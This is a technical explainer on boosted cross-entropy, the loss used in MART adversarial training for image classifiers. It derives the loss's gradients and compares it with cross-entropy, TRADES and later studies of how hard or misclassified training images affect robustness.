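# Boosted cross-entropy in adversarial training: what it changes and when it helps

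## What is adversarial training, and where does the loss function come in?

Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) is a loss function for training image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. A loss function assigns each prediction a number that is smaller for better predictions, and training adjusts the classifier to make that number smaller. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou et al., 2020) introduced BCE as part of a method called MART (Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training). Elsewhere in machine learning, BCE usually stands for binary cross-entropy, a different loss.

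MART is a variant of adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images instead of ordinary ones. Most other early defences failed once researchers attacked them properly, but adversarial training held up. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still count it among the most effective methods, with MART as one of its benchmark algorithms. However, networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on ordinary images.

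### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier here is a neural network with adjustable weights θ that assigns an image x to one of K classes. Its last layer produces K raw scores, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. For example, a photograph of a cat might produce logits of 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0 for the classes cat, dog, frog and truck. The exponentials of these are about 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The prediction is "cat", which is correct, but its probability is only 0.1 higher than that of "dog".

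Experiments in this field mostly use small colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labelled training images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images in 100 classes, so only 500 per class. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers.

A natural example x is an unmodified image. An adversarial example x′ = x + δ adds a perturbation δ that makes the classifier err while staying within a fixed bound. The bound is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, which some papers round to 0.031. This means the attacker can change each of a pixel's three colour values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and can change all 3,072 values in an image at once. The bound is a crude substitute for "looks the same to a person", which nobody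 has managed to define precisely.

### A maximisation inside a minimisation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated adversarial training as a min-max problem, and later methods mostly start from their version:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

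Here y is the true class, L is the loss and 𝔼 is the average over examples. The inner step, the maximisation, holds the weights fixed and finds the permitted perturbation that makes the loss largest. The outer step, the minimisation, holds the perturbations fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Training alternates between the two steps, batch after batch.

Solving the inner step exactly is out of reach for networks of useful size, so in practice an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD starts from a random point within the bound and repeats one update:

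$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The update moves every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection Π moves any value that has left the permitted range back into it. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2/255 for each training image. Ten steps is now common, as in *ExGrad* (2026). Each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

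An experiment by Mądry and colleagues bears on whether a handful of steps is enough. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and examined the loss it reached. The end points lay far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not reach a much higher loss. This is good evidence about how high the loss can go, but weaker evidence about whether the classifier errs, because loss and error are different measures.

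The outer step updates the weights with a normal gradient step, treating the perturbed image as an ordinary training image. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their training runs.

### Why the error count needs a substitute

What one would really like to minimise is the error count: 1 for a misclassified example, 0 for a correct one. Gradient methods cannot do this directly. The count stays flat under small changes of the weights and then jumps when a prediction flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, note that minimising it is NP-hard in general even without any perturbation. Training therefore uses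 a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count. The usual choice is cross-entropy (CE), minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p, y) = -\log p_y$$

For the cat photograph, CE is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. It would be 0.11 if the true-class probability were 0.9 and 4.6 if it were 0.01.

CE depends only on the probability the model gives the true class. If the model gives the true class, "cat", a probability of 0.4 and each of the three wrong classes 0.2, its prediction is correct. If it instead gives "dog" 0.58 and the other two wrong classes 0.01 each, its prediction is wrong, but CE is 0.92 in both cases.

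This looseness is tolerable in the outer step. When a classifier errs, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so CE is at least ln 2, about 0.69. CE divided by ln 2 is therefore never smaller than the error count, and driving its average towards zero drives the errors towards zero too. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argues that the inner step has no such guarantee, because an attacker who maximises an upper bound on the error can reach a high value without causing any error.

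To put numbers on their example, suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. Perturbation A gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Perturbation B gives the true class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. CE is 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B, so an attacker maximising CE picks A. But the model still classifies A correctly, and only B is an adversarial example.

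So the two steps can use different losses, and Robey and colleagues think they should. Their attacker maximises the highest wrong logit minus the true logit, which is positive exactly when the classifier errs, while the outer step still minimises an upper bound on the classification error, such as CE. The argument seems right, but using different losses has not produced a clear gain in training. Robey and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of standard methods. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, used a similar margin loss in the inner step of standard adversarial training and got slightly less robust networks than with CE.

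In MART, Wang and colleagues also use different losses for the two steps, but the other way round. They use CE to find the adversarial example and BCE only to update the weights. BCE therefore changes what the network learns from adversarial examples, but not how they are found.

### The losses of standard adversarial training and TRADES

Standard adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, uses cross-entropy on the adversarial example in both steps. The natural example is only the starting point for the attack.

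TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, splits a classifier's errors under attack into two kinds. Either the classifier already misclassifies the natural image, or it classifies that image correctly but a decision boundary is close enough for the attacker to cross. The TRADES loss addresses the first kind with CE on the natural image and the second with a term that penalizes changes in the prediction under perturbation.

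That further term needs a measure of how far apart two predictions are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between probability vectors p and q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the network gives the natural cat photograph the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the adversarial version 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.21 with the natural prediction first and 0.24 with the adversarial one first. The order matters a little, and papers differ on which to use. Wang and colleagues write TRADES with the natural prediction first, Gowal and colleagues put the adversarial one first, and Zhang and colleagues allow either.

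| Method | Inner step maximises | Outer step minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | $\mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y)$ | $\mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y)$ |
| TRADES | $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x'))$ | $\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x'))$ |

For the cat, standard adversarial training gives a loss of 0.92, from the adversarial prediction alone. TRADES with β = 6, the usual setting on CIFAR-10, gives 0.36 for the natural example plus six times 0.21, or about 1.63. The two totals are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better.

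The weight β controls the trade-off between the two aims. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack rose from about 45% to 51% and accuracy on natural images fell from 87% to 82%. TRADES adds a little random noise to the natural image before the first PGD step, because the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the image itself, which would give PGD no direction to step in.

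The TRADES loss compares only the prediction for the natural example with the true label. If the network misclassifies a natural image of a cat as a dog, the KL term is still lower when the predictions for the natural and adversarial images agree, even if both are "dog".

### How researchers measure robustness

Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of the whole test set that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so an image misclassified without any attack also counts as a failure. In the usual white-box setting, the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients.

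Measured robustness depends on the attack used. An attack may miss an adversarial example that exists, so a stronger attack can only lower the measured robust accuracy. As Jung and Szyller (2026) stress in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, such results are evidence of robustness under the tested conditions, not a guarantee.

For years the customary test was PGD-20, which is PGD with twenty steps. Researchers now regard it as weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and to CE as the quantity it maximises. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune:

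- a version of PGD on CE that adjusts its own step size;
- the same algorithm on a rescaled gap between logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the common standard for measuring robustness.

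Even a soundly trained network scores a few points lower under the stronger test, AutoAttack. In *ExGrad*, a large CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training scores 55.2% under PGD-20 and 51.8% under AutoAttack. The self-adjusting step size accounts for less than one point of that drop. Nearly all the rest appears when the attack's objective switches from CE to the difference between logits, which is consistent with Robey and colleagues' criticism of CE as an attacker's objective.

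Much larger gaps are a sign of gradient masking, where gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist, so the network looks more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences at a leading conference depended on a form of masking, but judged standard adversarial training to be free of it. Masking can be unintentional. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant, for instance, leaves every prediction unchanged but can push the true-class probability so close to one that the gradient of CE rounds to zero. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested kept 79.7% accuracy under the CE-based attack but only 40.2% under all four attacks together.

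## What does boosted cross-entropy add to cross-entropy?

BCE adds a penalty on the probability that the network gives to the strongest wrong class. Let y be the true class and m the strongest wrong class, meaning the class with the highest probability among all classes except y. With every probability taken from the adversarial example x′, the loss is

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'), y) = -\log p_y - \log(1 - p_m), \qquad p_m = \max_{k \neq y} p_k$$

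The first part is ordinary CE. Wang and colleagues call the second part a margin term. It is close to zero when the strongest wrong class has almost no probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches one. For the cat photograph with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the strongest wrong class is "dog", at 0.3. CE is 0.92, the margin term is −ln 0.7 = 0.36, and BCE is 1.27.

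The margin term also appears in research on complementary labels, which name a class that an image does not belong to. *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) lists −log(1 − p) among the established losses for learning from a label such as "not a dog". For an adversarial example of a cat, BCE in effect trains on two labels, "cat" and "not a dog", where "dog" stands for the wrong class to which the network currently gives the highest probability. The second label follows from the first, so it adds no information and only strengthens the penalty for a mistake that CE already penalises.

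Boosted cross-entropy (BCE) trains a single network, although "boosting" usually means combining many classifiers into a stronger one. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies boosting in that usual sense to adversarial robustness. Wang and colleagues describe BCE as "just a simple boost" and add that other boosted losses could also work.

The abbreviation BCE can also cause confusion because it is used for binary cross-entropy, as in *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (2023). If s is the predicted probability of "yes", binary cross-entropy is −log s when the label is "yes" and −log(1 − s) when it is "no". Boosted cross-entropy always adds a term of each form, and the two terms use the probabilities of different classes.

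### Between one and two times cross-entropy

The margin term can never exceed CE. The probabilities add up to one, so 1 − p_m is the total probability of every class other than m. That total includes p_y, which gives

$$p_y \;\le\; 1 - p_m \;\le\; 1$$

Taking minus the logarithm reverses the inequalities:

$$0 \;\le\; -\log(1 - p_m) \;\le\; -\log p_y$$

Adding CE to each part gives the bounds:

$$\mathrm{CE} \;\le\; \mathrm{BCE} \;\le\; 2\,\mathrm{CE}$$

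With two classes, m is the only wrong class, so 1 − p_m equals p_y and BCE is exactly 2·CE. Doubling a loss doesn't change which predictions have lower loss, and in plain gradient descent it has the same effect as doubling the step size. The margin term therefore changes the shape of the loss only when there are three or more classes.

With three or more classes, BCE depends on how the probability not assigned to the true class is split among the wrong classes. Suppose the true class has probability 0.4 in a ten-class problem. CE is then 0.92, however the other 0.6 is split. If the nine wrong classes share the 0.6 equally, p_m is 0.067, the margin term is 0.07 and BCE is 0.99. If one wrong class has nearly all of it, the margin term is close to 0.92 and BCE is close to 1.83.

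A rearrangement shows more exactly what BCE adds. Let q be the probability the true class would have if one ruled out m and rescaled the rest:

$$q = \frac{p_y}{1 - p_m}$$

Then p_y = q(1 − p_m), and the two losses become

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log(1 - p_m) - \log q$$

$$\mathrm{BCE} = -2\log(1 - p_m) - \log q$$

So CE already contains the margin term once. One can read CE as the total loss on two questions asked in turn: is this image a dog, and if not, is it a cat or something else? BCE counts the loss on the dog question twice and the loss on the second question once. With two classes, q is one, so only the dog question contributes and BCE is twice CE.

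### The gradient on each logit

The effect of the margin term is clearest in the gradient, because training uses the gradient to update the network. A training step lowers a logit if its gradient is positive and raises it if the gradient is negative.

The gradient of cross-entropy (CE) with respect to logit z_k is p_k for a wrong class and −(1 − p_y) for the true class. Gradient descent on CE therefore raises the true logit and lowers each wrong logit in proportion to that class's probability.

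For the margin term, the starting point is the derivative of a softmax probability:

$$\frac{\partial p_m}{\partial z_m} = p_m(1 - p_m), \qquad \frac{\partial p_m}{\partial z_k} = -p_m p_k \quad (k \neq m)$$

The derivative of −log(1 − p_m) with respect to p_m is 1/(1 − p_m). By the chain rule, the margin term has gradient

$$p_m \;\text{ on } z_m, \qquad -\frac{p_m\,p_k}{1 - p_m} \;\text{ on every other } z_k$$

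On its own, then, the margin term lowers the strongest wrong logit and raises all the others, including those of the other wrong classes. It divides the upward push among them in proportion to their probabilities. Adding the CE gradient gives the gradient of BCE:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{BCE}}{\partial z_m} = 2p_m$$

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{BCE}}{\partial z_y} = -(1 - p_y) - \frac{p_m\,p_y}{1 - p_m}$$

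$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{BCE}}{\partial z_j} = \frac{p_j(1 - 2p_m)}{1 - p_m} \quad \text{for any other class } j$$

Boosted cross-entropy pushes down the logit of the strongest wrong class exactly twice as hard as CE does. It also pushes up the logit of the true class harder than CE does, by an amount that varies. It pushes down the logits of the remaining wrong classes less than CE does. This last push falls to zero when p_m, the probability of the strongest wrong class, is one half, and above one half the training step raises those logits.

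A confidently wrong prediction can make BCE arbitrarily large, but none of these gradients on the logits exceeds 2 in size. The corresponding limit under CE is 1.

The loss has a kink where the two most probable wrong classes tie. Suppose "dog" and "frog" both have a probability of about 0.21. Whichever is marginally ahead gets a gradient of 0.42, while the other gets 0.15. A tiny change in the prediction can swap the two values. The loss stays continuous across the tie, but the larger gradient may alternate between the two classes over successive training steps.

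Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) had earlier derived the same gradient, including the reversal at one half, in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, where they tried to make language models repeat themselves less. They added −α log(1 − p) to the usual loss for words that the model should avoid, such as words already used in the passage. With α = 1 and a single word to avoid, their loss has the same form as BCE. The main difference is that they take the words to avoid from the preceding text, while BCE takes the strongest wrong class from the network's current prediction.

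### Three predictions compared

Three predictions for the same cat photograph illustrate this. The classes are again cat, dog, frog and truck, in that order.

- In prediction A, (0.4, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05), "dog" is a single strong rival and the network errs.
- In prediction B, (0.4, 0.22, 0.2, 0.18), the wrong classes share their probability almost evenly and the network is right.
- In prediction C, (0.1, 0.8, 0.05, 0.05), the network is confidently wrong.

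CE is 0.916 for both A and B, since the true class has probability 0.4 in both. The margin term is −ln 0.5, or 0.693, for A and −ln 0.78, or 0.248, for B. BCE is 1.609 for A and 1.165 for B, so A, the misclassified example, has the higher loss.

| Prediction | Loss | Value | Cat (true) | Dog | Frog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0.4, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05) | CE | 0.916 | −0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
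| | BCE | 1.609 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0.4, 0.22, 0.2, 0.18) | CE | 0.916 | −0.60 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| | BCE | 1.165 | −0.71 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| C: (0.1, 0.8, 0.05, 0.05) | CE | 2.303 | −0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| | BCE | 3.912 | −1.30 | 1.60 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The last four columns give the gradient on each logit. The gradients in each row add up to zero, apart from rounding, because adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

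For A, the strongest wrong class has a probability of exactly one half, and BCE acts only on "cat" and "dog". For B, CE spreads its downward push over three wrong classes with similar probabilities. "Dog" receives 37% of the downward push under CE and 62% under BCE, although it is only slightly more probable than "frog". This small difference probably doesn't justify so much extra push on "dog", since an attacker could turn the image into a frog almost as easily as into a dog.

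For C, BCE raises the logits of "frog" and "truck", which are also wrong. Suppose training could change the logits directly, by the amounts in the table. One step would change the probabilities from (0.1, 0.8, 0.05, 0.05) to about (0.35, 0.51, 0.07, 0.07) under CE, and to about (0.57, 0.25, 0.09, 0.09) under BCE. "Frog" and "truck" gain probability under both losses, because "dog" loses so much, but they gain about twice as much under BCE. The true class also gains far more under BCE, enough to make the prediction correct. After that step, the strongest wrong class has a probability below one half, so the next step would lower the logits of "frog" and "truck".

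C is a fairly favourable case, because "cat" has half of the probability not assigned to "dog". The margin term divides its upward push in proportion to existing probabilities, so it helps the true class little when the network gives that class a very low probability. With probabilities (0.01, 0.8, 0.095, 0.095), the margin term contributes 0.04 to the pull on "cat" and 0.38 to each of the pulls on "frog" and "truck". CE alone pulls "cat" up with 0.99, so BCE brings the total only to 1.03. On the worst misclassifications, then, the margin term mostly moves the network away from its current wrong answer, and nearly all of the pull towards the right one comes from CE.

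*Straight to the Gradient* (2021), also on text generation, raises a more serious objection to losses of this form. It points out that once the unwanted word's probability exceeds one half (for α = 1), the gradient on the correct word's logit grows as the correct word becomes more probable. It argues that because training shrinks gradients towards zero, training would then lower the correct word's probability.

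The observation about size is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because gradient descent moves each logit against the sign of its gradient and does not minimize the gradient's size. The gradient on the true logit is negative for every possible prediction, so a step on the logits always raises the true logit. In C, the strongest wrong class has probability 0.8, well above the threshold, and the step still raised the probability of "cat" from 0.1 to 0.57.

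### In what sense this reweights cross-entropy

Several adversarial training methods, including *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021), give some examples more weight than others. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, write the general form as an average of w·CE, where w is a non-negative weight for each example. In the 2021 method, w rises as the true-class probability minus the highest wrong-class probability falls. That difference is −0.1 for A and 0.18 for B, so this kind of weighting can also give different losses to two predictions that CE treats alike.

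BCE looks similar if one considers only the true logit. Dividing the BCE gradient on that logit by the CE gradient gives the factor by which the pull increases:

$$1 + \frac{p_m\,p_y}{(1 - p_m)(1 - p_y)}$$

This factor is 1.67 for A, 1.19 for B and 1.44 for C. The fraction in it is the product of p_m/(1 − p_y), the most likely wrong class's share of the total wrong-class probability, and p_y/(1 − p_m), the quantity q from before. Neither can exceed one, so the factor lies between 1 and 2. It is close to 2 when the true class and one wrong class together have nearly all the probability. For the badly misclassified example above, with 0.01 for "cat", it is only 1.04. If this factor were an example weight, it would give the hardest examples almost no extra weight.

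But it is not an example weight, because an example weight multiplies the gradients on all the logits by the same number. In C, a weight of 1.44 would match BCE on the true logit, but the full gradient would be about (−1.30, 1.16, 0.07, 0.07), while the BCE gradient is (−1.30, 1.60, −0.15, −0.15). No non-negative weight can change the sign of the last two entries, and none can make them zero, as they are in A, without making the others zero too. The gradient for each network parameter is the sum of these logit gradients, each multiplied by the parameter's effect on that logit. Changing the ratios between the logit gradients therefore changes the direction of the parameter update.

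BCE changes the direction of the gradient moderately: in the four-dimensional space of logits, the angle between the CE and BCE gradients is about 7 degrees for A, 15 for B and 13 for C. BCE mostly pushes in the same direction as CE, but harder, and concentrates more of the push on one rival. Part of its effect could therefore come from a larger step size, which matters when comparing networks trained with the two losses at the same settings.

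Kanai and colleagues group MART with methods that weight examples by importance, which describes MART's weighted KL term better than it describes BCE. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) likewise notes that MART puts its explicit weights on the KL divergence and not directly on the adversarial loss. BCE instead reweights the two parts of CE within each example, doubling −log(1 − p_m) and leaving −log q unchanged.

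### How it differs from the Carlini–Wagner margin

Wang and colleagues write that an earlier attack used a similar idea to make adversarial examples stronger. Wang, Ye and colleagues later went a little further and described BCE as inspired by that attack. The attack comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier output a chosen target class t, and compared seven functions that an attacker could minimise to get there. One of the best, on which they built their final attacks, was the gap between logits:

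$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The gap falls to zero when the target class's logit equals the largest of the other logits. The constant κ sets how far beyond that point the attack continues, and Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0. If the attacker will accept any error, the corresponding quantity to minimise is the logit margin z_y − z_m. This is the objective of Robey and colleagues' attacker with the sign reversed.

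Their comparison also showed that an attack's success depends on whether it measures the gap in logits or in probabilities. On handwritten digits, in what they call the average case, the attack on the logit gap found an adversarial example for every image. The attack on the same gap in probabilities succeeded for only 44% to 74% of images, depending on how it kept pixel values within their valid range. They attributed the poor results of two other objectives based on softmax probabilities to gradients that are tiny around the original image and grow very quickly as the attack moves away from it.

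The margin term in BCE uses probabilities rather than logits, and it does not measure a gap because it contains p_m but not p_y. With the true class listed first, the predictions (0.5, 0.45, 0.04, 0.01) and (0.2, 0.45, 0.2, 0.15) have the same margin term, 0.60, although the first is correct and the second is wrong. Their logit margins are 0.11 and −0.81. Only the CE term in BCE distinguishes the two predictions.

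Still, the name "margin term" is partly justified. A training step on CE widens the logit margin in proportion to 1 − p_y + p_m, the combined size of the gradients on the true logit and the strongest wrong logit. The margin term enlarges both gradients, raising their combined size from 1.1 under CE to 2.0 under BCE for A, from 0.82 to 1.15 for B, and from 1.7 to 2.9 for C. When p_m is exactly one half, the BCE gradient is −1 on the true logit, 1 on the strongest wrong logit and 0 on the rest, whatever the other probabilities are. This is the gradient of z_m − z_y, the negative of the logit margin.

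Away from that point the two behave differently. A loss of z_m − z_y has the same gradient on those two logits for every example, however safe the prediction already is. BCE's gradient, like CE's, shrinks as the prediction becomes safer. For the prediction (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) it is only −0.04 on the true logit and 0.02 on whichever wrong class is marginally ahead. Kanai and colleagues use z_m − z_y to examine trained networks but reject it as a training loss, partly because it ignores all the other logits. BCE pushes those logits down through its CE part, but less than CE alone would, and not at all when p_m is one half or more.

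## Why did its authors replace cross-entropy?

An experiment on misclassified training images motivates MART as a whole, while a short remark about decision boundaries motivates its use of BCE. The experiment is the stronger argument, but it tested a loss term other than BCE.

### The experiment on misclassified images

Strictly defined, an adversarial example starts from an image that the classifier gets right. Wang and colleagues noticed that adversarial training nonetheless perturbs every training image, including those the network already misclassifies. They wanted to know whether correctly classified and misclassified images matter equally for robustness.

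They trained an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, using ten PGD steps and the usual bound of 8/255. The network misclassified 13% of the natural training images, about 6,500. These images formed one subset, and an equal number of correctly classified images formed another. They then retrained the same network several times, changing the treatment of only one subset each time, and measured robust accuracy on the test set under PGD-20.

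They tried leaving the images in the subset unperturbed. They also tried a weak attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient step instead of ten. Finally, they kept the strong attack but added a KL term like the one in TRADES to the loss.

| Change to the subset | Effect on robustness if misclassified | Effect on robustness if correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Sharp drop | Slight change |
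| One-step attack | Almost no change | Some drop |
| KL term added to CE | Clear gain | Smaller gain |

Wang and colleagues concluded that misclassified images have a large influence on robustness, and that for these images the loss in the outer step matters far more than the strength of the attack in the inner step. A weak attack is plausibly enough for these images because the model already gets them wrong without one.

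The experiment used a fixed list of misclassified images from the first network, although a retrained network may get some of them right. Misclassified images are also the hardest ones in the training set, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of misclassification from that of difficulty. A third subset, of images that the network only just gets right, would have helped. The experiment also tested only one small network, and only against PGD-20.

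### The separate reason for BCE

The successful change to the loss was a KL term, so the experiment supports MART's weighted KL term and not BCE. This term multiplies the divergence between the natural and adversarial predictions by one minus the true-class probability on the natural image, which gives the most weight to misclassified images.

BCE uses only the adversarial prediction, so it treats an image that the network misclassified before the attack the same as one that the attack pushed over the decision boundary. Suppose two cat photographs have the same adversarial prediction, (0.4, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05), but the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.7 on the first natural image and 0.3 on the second. BCE is 1.61 for both, but the weight on the KL term is 0.3 for the first photograph and 0.7 for the second.

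Wang and colleagues give a different reason for BCE itself. They argue that adversarial examples make the decision boundary more complicated, so classifying them takes a stronger classifier than classifying natural images. They cite Mądry and colleagues, who had used larger networks for this purpose. They also describe the margin term as a way to improve the classifier's decision margin.

The premise is reasonable, but the evidence about network size does not carry over to the choice of BCE as the loss. A larger network can represent boundaries that a smaller one cannot, while a new loss only affects which of the possible boundaries training finds.

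A more charitable reading is that the network could represent a better boundary, but CE does not push it hard enough to find one. Wang and colleagues seem to mean something like this when they attribute MART's lower robustness with CE instead of BCE to "insufficient learning". But this would justify any loss that pushes harder, including CE multiplied by a constant.

The boundary between two classes can be arbitrarily complicated, so the argument applies fully to the two-class case, yet BCE is then just twice CE. The argument therefore doesn't explain the choice of this particular formula, which rests on how well it performed. That fits the paper's remark that "other boosted losses could also work here".

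### Does it help to train harder on hard images?

Both of MART's components place more emphasis on examples that the network gets wrong. Several later papers argue that adversarial training already emphasizes hard images too much.

Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022), in *A3T*, object to how adversarial training perturbs misclassified images. The attack always moves an image in the direction that raises the loss for its true class. This moves a correctly classified image towards the decision boundary and, if the attack succeeds, across it. A misclassified image is already across, so the attack moves it deeper into the wrong class's region.

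Altinisik and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with two classes and the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1. A point at (0.3, 0.4) belongs above the line, but its coordinates sum to 0.7, so the classifier gets it wrong. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1, the standard attack moves the point to (0.2, 0.3), where the sum is 0.5, even farther from the boundary. To classify that example correctly, a network has to bend its boundary a long way around a single point, and a large network is flexible enough to do so. They argue that this produces a ragged boundary and overfitting.

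Their alternative, A3T (Accuracy Aware Adversarial Training), attacks the class that the network currently predicts instead of the true class. Nothing changes for correctly classified images. The misclassified point above moves to (0.4, 0.5), closer to the boundary, and the network still trains on its true label. They prove that, for linear two-class models, this example never lies farther from the boundary than the standard one. The effect is less clear with ten classes, because a step away from "dog" can lead to "frog" instead of "cat".

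Altinisik and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, a large network common in this field. They trained MART with cross-entropy because they reasoned that any adversarial training method could adopt boosted cross-entropy. They too, then, regarded boosted cross-entropy as separate from the question of misclassified images.

| Method | Natural accuracy | PGD-20, best epoch | PGD-20, last epoch |
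|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 52.7% | 49.3% |
| MART with CE | 84.2% | 56.3% | 52.2% |
| A3T | 89.0% | 54.6% | 52.4% |

These results conflict with the 2020 experiment, in which leaving misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced robustness. A3T perturbs those images in the opposite direction from the attack, so one would expect it to do worse than standard adversarial training, but it scores about two points higher at its best epoch. However, the figures for standard training are identical to those Wang and colleagues had published, so part of the gain may come from different code or settings. A3T also recomputes at each update which images count as misclassified, while the 2020 experiment used a fixed list.

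The evidence on overfitting is mixed. Robust accuracy still falls by 2.2 points between the best and last epochs with A3T, compared with 3.4 with standard training and 4.1 with MART using CE. Altinisik and colleagues concede that the treatment of misclassified images is not the main cause of the decline. If their objection is right, BCE should make overfitting somewhat worse, since it increases the loss on the examples they consider harmful, but they did not test this.

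Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They scored each CIFAR-10 training image by how often the network misclassified its natural version during training, so their hardest images should overlap heavily with the misclassified subset studied in 2020. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% under a strong attack called Adaptive Auto Attack, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.7%.

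Two further experiments suggest why. The network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when it trained on them, but 0% when it did not. It had memorised these images, and nothing it learned from the others carried over to them. Lee and colleagues then gave the hardest images random labels, and robust accuracy on the test set hardly changed. It fell when they randomised the labels of the 5,000 easiest images instead.

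This need not contradict the claim that misclassified images matter greatly for robustness, because removing an image is different from leaving it unperturbed. Lee and colleagues argue that hard images contain mostly non-robust features, patterns that help to predict the label but that an attacker can reverse within the permitted bound. If so, training on these images unperturbed lets a network learn to rely on such patterns, and removing the images prevents this. Removing hard images could then be the best of the three treatments for robustness, followed by perturbing them and then leaving them unperturbed. Natural accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7% when Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 hardest images, which fits this explanation. It remains a conjecture until someone compares all three treatments on one network under one attack.

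The choice of attack may matter too, and the 2020 experiment used only PGD. In another comparison, Lee and colleagues removed the hardest tenth of the images only after epoch 90. Robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 52.6% under Adaptive Auto Attack but fell from 56.4% to 56.2% under PGD.

Lee and colleagues proposed softer labels, which require the network to show less confidence in the true class of harder images. They chose this over removing images partly because the right number to remove varied with the size of the perturbation. Adding softer labels to MART raised robust accuracy from 52.2% to 53.2% under the strong attack. This result counts somewhat against the "insufficient learning" explanation, because softer labels relax the demand on hard images while BCE tightens it.

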